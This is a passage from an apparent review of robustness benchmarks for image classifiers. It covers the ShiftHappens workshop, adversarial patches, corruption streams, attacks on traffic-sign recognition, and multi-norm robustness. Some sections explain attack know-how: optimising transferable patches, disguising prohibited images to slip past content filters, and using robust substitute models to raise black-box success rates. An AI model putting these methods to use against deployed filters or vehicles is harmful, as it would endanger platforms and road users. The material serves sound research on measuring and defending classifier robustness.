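Reviewers had three criteria. For correctness, the labels had to make sense to a person, and images of unknown classes could not contain any object from a known class. With large datasets, reviewers would check random samples and the worst mistakes of some models. For novelty, a dataset had to offer more insight than ordinary ImageNet accuracy does, for instance by being closer to practical use or by showing a weakness that theory predicts. For difficulty, the task had to challenge current models. Ideally, people would find it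 easy but some models would fail "moderately or spectacularly", which the organisers planned to check by running a set of standard models.

These criteria do not fully match the workshop's premise, because a test can be correct, new and difficult and still rank models in the same order as clean ImageNet does. ImageNet-C had this problem. Contributors had to analyse how their task challenges some existing models, but did not have to show that it ranks models differently. Selecting for difficulty also turns the suite into a collection of known weaknesses, so a model's average score on it would not estimate its accuracy in any real setting.

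The schedule was also tight: submissions closed on 3 June, decisions followed on 13 June, and the final data and code were due by 1 July. A submission needed only sample data and a proof of concept, so reviewers could accept a dataset before it was complete.

### Adding a test to the package

A contributor writes each test as a `Task`, a piece of Python code with a fixed outline. Shift Happens' *Welcome to the API docs of the ShiftHappens benchmark!* explains the parts:

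1. A setup function downloads the images and their labels.
2. A declaration states which outputs the task needs from a model. The choices are predicted labels, a confidence for each of the 1,000 classes, an uncertainty for each class, a score for how likely the image is to show an unknown class, and the network's internal features.
3. An optional function gives the model unlabelled images before the test starts, for models that can adapt to new conditions.
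4. An evaluation function asks the model for its predictions and calculates any metrics the contributor likes.
5. At least one of these has to be a summary metric, which belongs to a category such as robustness or calibration. The package averages results within each category.
6. A registration line adds the task to the list that the package runs on every model.

Glare, which Mintun's group named as a corruption that standard tests could miss, makes a good example. In simplified code, a contributor might add it like this:

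```
register_task(name="Glare", data_folder="glare")
class Glare(Task, NeedsLabels):
    strength = parameter(default=3, options=(1, 2, 3, 4, 5))

    setup():
        download the glare images for this strength, and their labels

    prepare():
        return nothing     # or unlabelled images, for models that adapt

    evaluate(model):
        predicted = model.predict(images)
        accuracy  = share of predicted labels that are correct
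        return TaskResult(accuracy=accuracy,
                          summary_metrics={Robustness: "accuracy"})
```

The package can produce five tests, Glare_1 to Glare_5, from this one definition. If the contributor added a second setting with three colours of light, it could produce 15, one for each combination. The contributor still has to make and check the glare images.

When a model cannot supply an output that a task needs, the package skips the task and records no result. Shift Happens' *Source code for shifthappens.tasks.base* shows that the check for missing outputs covers labels, confidences and features, but not uncertainties or scores for unknown classes. Skipping lets very different models use the same suite, but two models' category averages may then cover different sets of tasks, in which case they are not comparable.

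The package has two other features that ImageNet-C's fixed folders of images lack. The unlabelled images for adaptation can come from a different setting than the test images, so a task can measure how well a model adapted to fog performs on snow. A task can also limit how many images a model receives at once, which matters because many adaptation methods work poorly on small batches.

### The 12 planned contributions

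Zimmermann and colleagues listed 12 full contributions on the project's GitHub page:

| Contribution | What it tests |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-Patch | Ready-made adversarial patches |
| Evaluating Model Robustness to Patch Perturbations | Changes confined to patches of an image |
| 3D Common Corruptions for Object Recognition | Corruptions that take depth into account |
| CCC: Continuously Changing Corruptions | Corruptions that change gradually over a long stream of images |
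| Lost in Translation | Simple shifts of the image |
| SI-Score | Changes in an object's size, position and rotation |
| MetaShift | Familiar objects in different contexts |
| ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing | Photographs converted into cartoons and pencil drawings |
| ImageNet-D | Six kinds of image, from photographs to quick sketches |
| When does dough become a bagel? | The mistakes that remain on ImageNet itself |
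| Classifiers Should Do Well Even on Their Worst Classes | Accuracy on a model's weakest classes |
| The Semantic Shift Benchmark | Detection of unknown classes |

The entries vary widely, and some are very different from tests of blur and noise. For example, *The Semantic Shift Benchmark* (Vaze et al., 2022) takes unknown classes from a larger version of ImageNet and sorts them into easy and hard ones by how close their meaning is to the known classes. For a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, a fox should be much harder to reject than an image of pure noise.

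The contributions came less from outsiders than the workshop's title, "Crowdsourcing metrics and test datasets beyond ImageNet", suggests. Four of the 12 have at least one organiser among their authors: CCC, ImageNet-D, Lost in Translation and the paper on worst classes. The programme also had posters on four projects not among the 12, including the OOD-CV photographs.

### ImageNet-Patch: an attack without gradients

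Tasks receive a model's answers as plain arrays of numbers. This keeps the package independent of the model's software framework, but it leaves out gradients, so tasks cannot run projected gradient descent, three of AutoAttack's four attacks, or ImageNet-UA's fog attack. A task could still run a black-box attack by querying the model repeatedly. But with 5,000 queries per image, Square Attack would need up to 25 million predictions for a test set of 5,000 images.

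An attack computed in advance fits ShiftHappens much better, because the result is just another folder of images. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) built the *ImageNet-Patch* dataset this way. An adversarial patch is a small block of pixels that makes a classifier misclassify an image containing it. An attacker can print the patch as a sticker and put it on a real object, so it has to work from different angles and positions, and often against a model the attacker cannot inspect.

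Pintor and colleagues therefore optimised each patch $\delta$ against three networks at once:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{20} L\big(\theta_m,\ x_j\oplus A\delta,\ y_t\big)\right].$$

Here $A$ is a random rotation and shift from the set $\mathcal{T}$, with rotations of up to 22.5 degrees and shifts of up to 68 pixels from the centre. The operator $\oplus$ pastes the patch onto $x_j$, one of 20 training images, and $\theta_m$ are the parameters of AlexNet, ResNet-18 or SqueezeNet. Lowering the loss for the target class $y_t$ makes all three networks more likely to choose that class.

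They made ten patches for ten target classes, among them banana, cup, sock and electric guitar. A patch measures 50 by 50 pixels and covers about 5% of the picture. They pasted each one onto the same 5,000 ImageNet images that RobustBench uses, which gave 50,000 attacked images. They then tested 127 models and looked closely at 15, three in each of five groups:

| Group | Accuracy with patches | How often the model chose the target class |
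|---|---|---|
| Networks used to make the patches | Low | Most often |
| Ordinary training | Modest drop | Less often |
| Adversarial training | Drop similar to ordinary training | Almost never |
| Training with data augmentation | Modest to severe drop | Slightly less often than with ordinary training |
| Much more training data | Highest of all groups | About as often as with augmentation |

The adversarially trained models made mistakes, but not the ones the attacker wanted. How much this protects a system depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants a car to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign would fail, but someone who wants to get a prohibited picture past a filter only needs the model to misclassify it.

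A patch can also cause errors by hiding part of the object. For comparison, Pintor and colleagues pasted random patches onto the images and found that the models' accuracy on these images was a linear function of their clean accuracy. A test with random patches would therefore add little information beyond clean accuracy, and the organisers made the same complaint about ImageNet-C.

Pintor and colleagues recommend their dataset only as a quick first check, because a patch optimised for a specific model should work at least as well against it as the dataset's ready-made patches.

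### Continuously Changing Corruptions

CCC tests models that keep learning while in use. In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts some of its parameters to the unlabelled images it is classifying, for instance when fog sets in. Over time, a model that trains on its own mistakes may end up worse than it started, a failure researchers call collapse.

*RDumb* (2023), a longer paper on the same benchmark, explains that the usual test for such models ran through ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions one after another, all at the highest severity. In that test, the conditions change abruptly, some stretches are much harder than others, and the whole sequence may be too short to reveal a collapse.

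*CCC* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) applies two corruptions to every image and divides ImageNet-C's severities into finer steps, so that one corruption can gradually replace another, such as fog giving way to snow. The image stream moves at random from one corruption to the next. To keep the difficulty steady, *CCC* sets the severities according to the accuracy of a model that does not adapt. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) lists the target accuracies as 40% for the easy version, 20% for the medium one and 0% for the hard one.

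Each version comes in three speeds of change and three random orderings. *Maintain Plasticity in Long-timescale Continual Test-time Adaptation* (2024) reports 7.5 million images per combination. All 27 combinations of version, speed and ordering would have 202.5 million images, 54 times as many as ImageNet-C.

Some later studies used much shorter streams. *RDumb++* (2026) tests methods on nine medium streams of one million images each, on the grounds that slow deterioration shows only at this scale. *Efficient Open Set Single Image Test Time Adaptation of Vision Language Models* (2024) used a stream of 300,000 images to test models trained on images and text together, with handwritten digits mixed in as an unknown class. Accuracy on the known classes was 18.37% without adaptation and 21.14% with the paper's method, the best of those compared. A method could look safe after 300,000 images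 and still collapse before a million, so CCC scores are comparable only between streams of the same length.

### Cartoons, drawings and other kinds of image

Collecting new pictures for 1,000 classes is slow and expensive. In *ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing*, Salvador and Oberman (2022) instead converted photographs that already had labels, as Hendrycks and Dietterich had done for ImageNet-C. They made the cartoons with a generative adversarial network, which learns to make images by competing with a second network that tries to spot the fakes ("adversarial" here does not refer to attacks on classifiers), and the coloured pencil drawings with simple image processing. Together the datasets take up 10.8 gigabytes. Salvador and Oberman report that existing ImageNet models are significantly less accurate on both.

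A photograph converted into a cartoon keeps its label, but it also keeps its original pose, proportions and scenery. A cartoonist might leave out the background and exaggerate a fox's tail. A good score is therefore stronger evidence that a model copes with altered colours and textures than that it recognises cartoons drawn by people.

*ImageNet-D* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) covers six kinds of image, labelled "Real", "Painting", "Clipart", "Sketch", "Infograph" and "Quickdraw". Its best EfficientNet-L2, a large model, misclassified 11.6% of clean ImageNet images and 29.2% of the "Real" ones, a 2.5-fold increase without any change of artistic style. Some of this increase may come from the labels, because a picture from another source can fit more than one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A different dataset from 2024, made with an image generator, is also called ImageNet-D, so a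 score reported under that name is ambiguous without the year.

### What came of it

The suite does not seem to have appeared in the form the organisers planned. In August 2025, three years after the workshop, Zimmermann and colleagues still had a notice on their GitHub page that they were merging the contributions. They had promised to add a citation for each contribution once it was in the package. The page had citations for older datasets such as ImageNet-C and ObjectNet, but for none of the 12 contributions. Public records do not show whether they never finished merging any of them, or merged some and stopped updating the page.

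The package came out only as an early test version. In November 2024, the Shift Happens page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, listed a single release, 0.0.1a0, and still described the workshop as a future event. The file is only 29.4 kilobytes, but its size proves little because tasks download their images separately.

There is no public trace of the scorecards or the joint paper, and no later study seems to have compared models on the whole suite. In a later summary on Rusak's website, Zimmermann and colleagues describe their aims in the past tense and mention neither the scorecards nor the paper.

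Some of the individual tests were much more widely used. Researchers were still using CCC in 2026, and RobustBench had added the 3D corruptions two months before the workshop. But the workshop gets little credit for CCC. *RDumb* introduces it as a new benchmark, and *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* cites *RDumb* as its origin.

The package probably stalled partly because contributors had little to gain from the final step of merging their code. Salvador and Oberman, for example, put their images online on 8 July 2022, two weeks before the workshop, and anyone could download them without installing `shifthappens`.

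## The case for starting from real attackers

Most of the tests that researchers contributed to ShiftHappens used changes they already studied, such as patches, corruptions and drawings. Adding more tests of this kind would still cover only changes that come from laboratory research. Critics want test designers to choose perturbations only after asking who would attack a classifier, what that person could change and what they would gain.

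### Attackers who need not keep changes small

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences. The attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may change it only within a small norm. They then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could see, and found no convincing case. Their other examples give attackers much more freedom:

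| Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody may notice a difference from the original image | None found |
| The content of a given image must survive | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally |
| The input must not look suspicious | Wearing a disguise to get past face recognition while guards watch |
| The input must carry a certain kind of content | Sending advertisements as image spam |
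| No limit | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People watching a pirated boxing match want the attack to succeed, so they tolerate cropping, borders and other obvious changes as long as they can follow the fight. A spammer can design an image from scratch, in which case there is no original to measure a distance from and the budget $\varepsilon$ has no meaning.

Stop signs are a common example in papers on small perturbations, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier. It takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every model. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

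Gilmer and colleagues also tested a network that the Mądry group had trained to recognise handwritten digits. At the time, nobody had broken it within its l-infinity budget. When Gilmer and colleagues ignored the budget and changed only background pixels, the digits stayed readable but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Even drawing a line across the image at a random angle fooled the network, typically within six tries.

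### How common attacks must be for a defence to pay off

An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Adversarial training usually makes this attack easier because it lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with the others on this point and explained why in a separate passage. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. In his view, developers should weigh clean accuracy against robust accuracy by estimating how often attackers will be present. If a share $p$ of all images are attacks, a model with clean accuracy $C$ and robust accuracy $R$ has an overall accuracy of

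$$(1-p)\,C + p\,R .$$

An ordinary ResNet-50 from Kaufmann and colleagues had 76.1% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy, while one with l-infinity training had 54.5% and 38.9%. The robust network makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than 36% of the images are attacks. If missing an attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold drops to about 5%. Newer defences lose less clean accuracy and so have lower thresholds, but calculating the threshold for a particular product requires knowing who attacks it and how much damage they do.

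### What attackers do in practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do. The team, which included people who worked at Meta and at security companies, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

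Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing samples, so experts checked them by hand. Most looked unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that phishers had used for decades. PromptRiskDB, a third-party collection of attack cases, lists 25 uses of a restyled company name, 23 of a blurry logo and 20 of a cropped logo. According to PromptRiskDB, other parts of the detection system still caught the pages.

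This sample could easily have missed optimised attacks because it contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A well-optimised attack can make a model misclassify a page with high confidence, and the experts would never have seen a page misclassified this way.

Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's four-layer spam filter. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The filter uses deep learning mainly in the last layer, which few events reach. Its response is delayed and combines several layers, so a spammer may not know which change helped. Square Attack, by contrast, assumes that an attacker can query the model directly 5,000 times and see each output immediately.

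Their third case was a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 but submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Counting queries therefore leaves out a large part of the effort behind an attack, the time people spend on it. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

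The evidence comes mostly from phishing and spam, and there seems to be little newer evidence on images. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns network intrusion, and it still relies on the same group for its statement that no known attacker has used gradients. Even if real attackers never compute gradients, some of them may still optimise by searching for weaknesses in other ways. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the best one.

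### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Field tests can show whether a laboratory attack works on a finished product. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that its attacks consistently fooled one commercial system under real driving conditions. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four vehicle models from leading brands in the United States and got very different results.

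Wang and colleagues tested published attacks that had worked on models the attacker could not inspect. The attacks used printed stickers to stop a car from recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. The researchers prepared the stickers on publicly available models, as an outsider would have to. They tried 30 combinations of attack, preparation model, sign and vehicle, and 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

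Poor copies of the attacks do not seem to be the reason. When Wang and colleagues repeated three of the attacks under the original laboratory conditions, two came within three percentage points of their published success rates and the third did much better. At least one function in a commercial system failed every time, a serious weakness that is not visible in the average. One of the attacks that succeeded had a published success rate below 20%, so the laboratory results were a poor guide even to which attacks would work.

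Wang and colleagues think that one major reason is memory. Once the cars in their study recognised a sign, they remembered it until they had passed it. To hide a sign, an attacker must therefore fool the car at every moment when it could recognise the sign. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, one success is enough. If there are $n$ such moments and the attack succeeds at each with an independent probability $q$, then

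$$P(\text{hide}) = q^n, \qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1-(1-q)^n .$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $n = 10$, an attack that works on 90% of single images would hide a sign only about 35% of the time, but would almost always produce a fake one. Real moments are not independent, and Wang and colleagues use a more detailed model. With memory included, some attacks with published success rates between about 50% and 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full access to the recognition model.

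Robust accuracy on single images can therefore understate a system's safety against hiding attacks, which memory makes harder, and overstate its safety against fake signs, where memory would help the attacker. The road tests covered only hiding attacks, so they do not show that commercial cars resist fake signs.

### Images altered to get past a content filter

Online platforms have to deal with people who disguise prohibited images. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark of 22 such obfuscations. The researchers, most of them at Google, write that these are similar to ones people have used against Google's own image filters.

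The obfuscations include colour changes, geometric changes, overlays, combinations of pictures, and effects made with machine learning. The changes can be drastic, as long as people can still tell what the picture shows. For each obfuscation, Stimberg and colleagues searched for the settings that most reduced one model's accuracy. They then looked at 50 examples and chose milder settings if more than two were unrecognisable.

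ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too fine for this test, since even people struggle to tell dog breeds apart in a heavily altered picture. The benchmark instead uses 16 broad classes that cover 207 of the original ones. Models may train on 19 of the obfuscations, and the other three are for testing. A model gets credit for an image only if it is right under all three:

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x\in X_k}\ \min_{j=1,2,3}\mathbf{1}\left[f(o_j(x))=k\right],$$

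where $X_k$ is the set of test images in class $k$ and $o_j$ is one of the three test obfuscations. The minimum represents an attacker who tries all three and needs only one to work. A model that is right on 80% of images under each obfuscation could score anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how much its errors overlap. Averaging by class also matters, because more than half of the images show dogs. Without it, a model that recognised dogs and nothing else would score almost 53%.

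Among more than 30 ready-made models, the vision transformer ViT-B8 had the best score, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same type. No model was best on every obfuscation, and the largest ConvNeXt beat the largest vision transformer on eight of the 22. AugMix, which is strong on ImageNet-C, helped greatly against a pattern of low-contrast triangles but not against an image placed in perspective inside another. MixUp, which trains on blends of two images, gave the largest overall improvement.

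Training on the 19 permitted obfuscations also improved accuracy on all eight variants of ImageNet that Stimberg and colleagues tried, although each extra obfuscation helped less than the one before. Adversarial training against small-norm attacks did not help against the obfuscations.

The test obfuscations are less new than they sound. The perspective one combines two that models are allowed to train on, so good results don't prove that a model could handle an entirely new obfuscation. Stimberg and colleagues also don't report how often each obfuscation occurs or which ones get past Google's filters, so outsiders have to take their word that the obfuscations resemble real attacks.

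### Attackers without access to the model

Most outsiders cannot inspect a commercial model, but they can prepare an attack on a substitute model, send queries to the target, or do both. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested whether defences that do well under AutoAttack also stop such attackers.

With a budget of 4/255, three recent black-box attacks succeeded on between 81% and 90% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50. The same attacks almost always failed against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and against Swin-L, the highest-ranked of the nine robust models they tested:

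| Attack | Attacker's access | Success, robust ResNet-50 | Success, Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | Substitute model | 2.92% | 1.03% |
| BASES | Substitute models and queries | 2.83% | 1.26% |
| TREMBA | Substitute models and queries | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| Square | Queries only | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| AutoAttack | Full access | 43.84% | 25.98% |

These results support the use of a fixed white-box test, since defences built to resist AutoAttack also resisted much weaker attackers. But among the very best models, a higher AutoAttack score brought almost no extra robustness to black-box attacks. One high-ranking defence, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, resisted several of these attacks less well than simple adversarial training did. Djilani and colleagues suspect that substitute models resemble the defence's ordinary network.

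Attackers can improve their chances by using robust models as substitutes, which they can easily get from RobustBench's public library. Against Swin-L, this raised the success rate of BASES from 1.26% to 12.55%. Against the ordinary ResNet-50, robust substitutes made attacks less successful, so an attacker has to guess what kind of model is behind the service.

All of these results are for small changes. An attacker who fails with a budget of 4/255 could instead try one of the disguises in Stimberg and colleagues' benchmark.

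### Missing incidents and tests that nobody can repeat

Supporters of laboratory tests can reply that real attacks leave few public traces. A platform that loses to an attacker has little reason to publish the details and may never learn how the attack worked. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this, writing that attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)". They call for forensic methods that could detect when they do.

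Past behaviour is also an uncertain guide to future attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the optimisation is cheap and the expensive part is building a tool that produces many varied attacks. Language models have since become much better at writing software, so building such a tool probably costs less now. Better defences against simple tricks would also give attackers more reason to try advanced attacks.

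Another reply is that field tests are hard to repeat and compare. Wang and colleagues do not name their four vehicle models, so nobody else can check the results on the same cars, and a manufacturer can change a car's software between two tests. Scores from two such studies would not belong on one leaderboard. Stimberg and colleagues avoid this problem by using fixed rules to add imitations of real disguises to public images. Their test is repeatable, but its disguises stay the same while attackers keep inventing new ones.

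### Small changes as a minimum standard

The third reply builds on Carlini and colleagues' belief that models that fail against tiny changes will also fail against realistic threats. If so, small-norm robustness is a minimum that every safe system should meet. The results for the undefended ResNet-50 support this view, since attackers with no access to the model could fool it on most images without visibly changing them. Someone who uploads a picture controls every pixel exactly, so such an attack is practical against an unprotected upload filter.

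The argument is weaker for cameras, because the traffic-sign tests show that a complete system can resist most attacks that work on its kind of model. Requiring a minimum level of resistance to small changes also tends to lower accuracy on clean images, and Gilmer and colleagues would want evidence that attackers use small changes before a developer accepts that loss. For upload filters, a sensible compromise is to require some resistance to small changes and test visible disguises separately, because Stimberg and colleagues found that training against small changes did not help with the disguises.

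### Disagreements about facts and about purpose

Some of this dispute is factual, and better evidence could settle it. Companies know more than researchers do about how often attackers optimise their images and which disguises work. Whether a model's error leads the whole product to make an error is also a factual question, and Wang and colleagues' road tests show how to study it.

The remaining disagreement is about what a benchmark is for. A company protecting an upload filter needs to know about its attackers, but a researcher studying why networks react to changes that people cannot see can do so without assuming a motivated attacker. RobustBench's maintainers defend their Lp-bounded tests partly on such scientific grounds, and Goodfellow makes a similar case for small-norm research. Gilmer and colleagues do not object to this research, but they want researchers to stop presenting it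 as security work unless they can describe a realistic threat.

The two purposes are connected, however. Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended small-norm attacks as a toy problem that would be easy to measure, and hoped its solution would generalise to other problems. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues thought the best solutions did little more than optimise the score and did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack.

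## Does robustness to one perturbation carry over to others?

If training a classifier to resist one kind of change made it resist the others, a benchmark would need only one good test. A high score against l-infinity attacks would then be a reason to expect good results on foggy, rotated or disguised pictures. If robustness does not carry over, a benchmark has to test every kind of change that matters where the classifier is used.

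Researchers have tested whether robustness carries over in two ways. Some train copies of the same network against different perturbations and test each copy on all of them. Others check whether existing models that do well on one test also do well on another. The two methods can give different answers because existing models also vary in size, design and training data, any of which can affect both scores.

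### A dataset where no classifier can resist both attacks

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that resisting one attack can rule out resisting another. They used an artificial dataset with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, which are equally common. Each example consists of $d+1$ numbers:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1).$$

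The second part means that $x_1$ to $x_d$ scatter around $y\eta$ in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The value of $\eta$ is small, a constant divided by $\sqrt{d}$. So $x_0$ is one strong clue to the class, and the other numbers are weak clues that become reliable only when a classifier adds them up.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, $\eta$ is 0.02 and $p$ is 95%. The theorem concerns an l-infinity budget of $2\eta$, here 0.04, and an l1 budget of 2. Two simple classifiers would then have these accuracies:

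| The classifier uses | No attack | l-infinity, 0.04 | l1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong clue only | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| The sum of the weak clues | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The l-infinity attacker can move every weak clue by 0.04, which shifts their average sum from 200 to −200, but it can barely change the strong clue. The l1 attacker can use its whole budget on the strong clue and change it from 1 to −1. Reversing the weak clues would take an l1 budget of 400.

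A cleverer classifier that combines both kinds of clue cannot escape the problem. Take an example of class +1 after the l-infinity attack has reversed its weak clues. The strong clue now points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. An example of class −1 whose strong clue the l1 attack has reversed looks exactly the same, so any answer is wrong for one of the two. Let $a$ be the probability that the classifier answers +1 in this situation, and $b$ the probability that it answers +1 when the strong clue points to −1 and the weak ones to +1. Its accuracies under the two attacks are

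$$\mathrm{Acc}_\infty = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+a-b), \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a+b),$$

and they always add up to 1. These are only two of the attacks that the budgets allow, so the worst-case accuracies add up to 1 at most. The average is therefore no better than 50%, which a classifier could get by always answering +1.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker result for l-infinity attacks combined with small rotations and shifts, but they warn that their dataset is far simpler than real images. The conflict also depends on the budgets. With an l1 budget below 1, the attacker could not reverse the strong clue, and a classifier that relied on it would resist both attacks.

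### The same conflict on CIFAR-10

On real images, the conflict is milder. Tramèr and Boneh trained wide networks on CIFAR-10 against an l-infinity budget of 4/255, an l1 budget of 2000/255, or both. The l1 budget would let an attacker change eight colour values by 250 steps each. In the last column, the attacker can use either type of attack on each image:

| Training | Clean accuracy | l-infinity | l1 | Either |
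|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity attacks | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| l1 attacks | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| The worse of the two for each image | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Robustness carried over much better from l1 to l-infinity attacks than in the other direction. The network trained on l1 attacks had three quarters of the l-infinity robustness of the network trained on l-infinity attacks, while the l-infinity-trained network had only a quarter of the l1-trained network's robustness to l1 attacks. A leaderboard that tested only l-infinity attacks would rank the l-infinity-trained network well above the l1-trained one, although the l1-trained network is much safer against an attacker who can choose between the two attacks.

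Training on both attacks gave 61.1% accuracy against both, about five points below 66.2%, the best possible result if the two did not conflict. The 61.1% is close to the network's accuracy under l1 attacks alone, so the two attacks mostly succeed on the same images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the perturbation.

Training against l-infinity attacks gave almost no robustness to spatial changes (rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels), and vice versa. The network trained on l-infinity attacks classified about 9% of images correctly under the worst spatial change, compared with 5.9% for the network with ordinary training. A network trained on spatial changes had 0.0% accuracy under l-infinity attacks. A network trained on both had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose either type.

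Even that figure overstated robustness, because an attacker can combine the two. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a weaker rotation or shift with a smaller l-infinity change, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Combining l1 and l-infinity changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. A suite that runs each attack separately can therefore miss a weakness to combinations.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which proposes another way to train against several norms, says that Tramèr and Boneh mention no random restarts, so some of these accuracies might be too high. But Tramèr and Boneh's description of the CIFAR-10 tests lists 20 restarts for the main attacks, so this concern seems misplaced.

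Later work has not removed the conflict. No model on MultiRobustBench resisted all of its attacks, although some of those attacks are stronger than the ones Tramèr and Boneh used.

### Apparent carry-over from a failed attack

Tramèr and Boneh also found a case where robustness only seemed to carry over. They trained a network on handwritten digits against l-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.3. The network had not been trained against l2 attacks, yet its accuracy was 78.1% under projected gradient descent with an l2 budget. An l2 attack that used no gradients reduced its accuracy to 14.0%.

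The cause was in the network's first layer, which had learned to filter out pixel values below about 0.3. Most pixels in a digit image are black, with a value of 0, and an l-infinity attack cannot raise them past that threshold. An l2 attack can, by changing fewer pixels by larger amounts. But the gradient at a black pixel is close to zero until the value passes 0.3, so a gradient attack cannot use it to find which pixels to change.

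Training a network on all three norms gave it only limited robustness. Networks trained against a single norm reached 91.1% accuracy against l-infinity attacks, 78.5% against l1 and 71.8% against l2, but the best network trained on all three reached only 52.4% when the attacker could choose among them. That network had learned the same threshold. Claims that robustness carries over to a new type of attack therefore need to be tested with strong attacks of that type, including some that don't use gradients.

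### From attacks to corruptions

Early studies also disagreed about whether robustness to attacks helps with blur, noise and weather. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes* (2019) found that the two kinds of robustness are independent, although training on a well-chosen set of common perturbations can help with an unknown one. It recommended training and testing with changes that lie between corruptions and attacks. ImageNet-UA's optimised fog and snow fit that description.

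Croce and colleagues got a more hopeful result when they tested the CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench's library on three variants of the dataset: CIFAR-10-C, which has common corruptions; CIFAR-10.1; and CINIC-10, which draws images from another source. Models with higher robust accuracy tended to be more accurate on all three. On CIFAR-10-C, adversarially trained models, especially those trained on l2 attacks, often did significantly better than normally trained ones. They also attacked the images in the new datasets, and models that were more robust on CIFAR-10 were more robust there too.

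Clean accuracy may explain part of the correlation. Croce and colleagues note that gains in robust accuracy often come with gains in clean accuracy, and a generally better model will do better on most tests. But clean accuracy cannot explain why adversarially trained models beat ordinary ones on CIFAR-10-C, since the ordinary ones are more accurate on clean images. The advantage of l2 training may arise because l2 models lose less clean accuracy, as Bunzel found.

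The benefit did not extend to ImageNet in Kaufmann and colleagues' tests, where an ordinary ResNet-50 beat an l2-trained one on ImageNet-C. Both findings can be right, since CIFAR-10 is a much simpler dataset and the library's models at that time were all ResNet variants.

In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ImageNet-R and several other datasets, and found that no method improved robustness on all of them.

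### Correlations across 326 classifiers

The largest recent comparison gives no simple answer either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured nine properties of 326 ImageNet classifiers, most of which had no adversarial training. Three of the properties are kinds of robustness, and each score is the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps. If $A$ is the clean accuracy, the scores for attacks and corruptions are

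$$\mathrm{AR} = \sqrt{\frac{A_{\mathrm{FGSM}}}{A}\cdot\frac{A_{\mathrm{PGD}}}{A}}, \qquad \mathrm{CR} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{corr}}}{A}.$$

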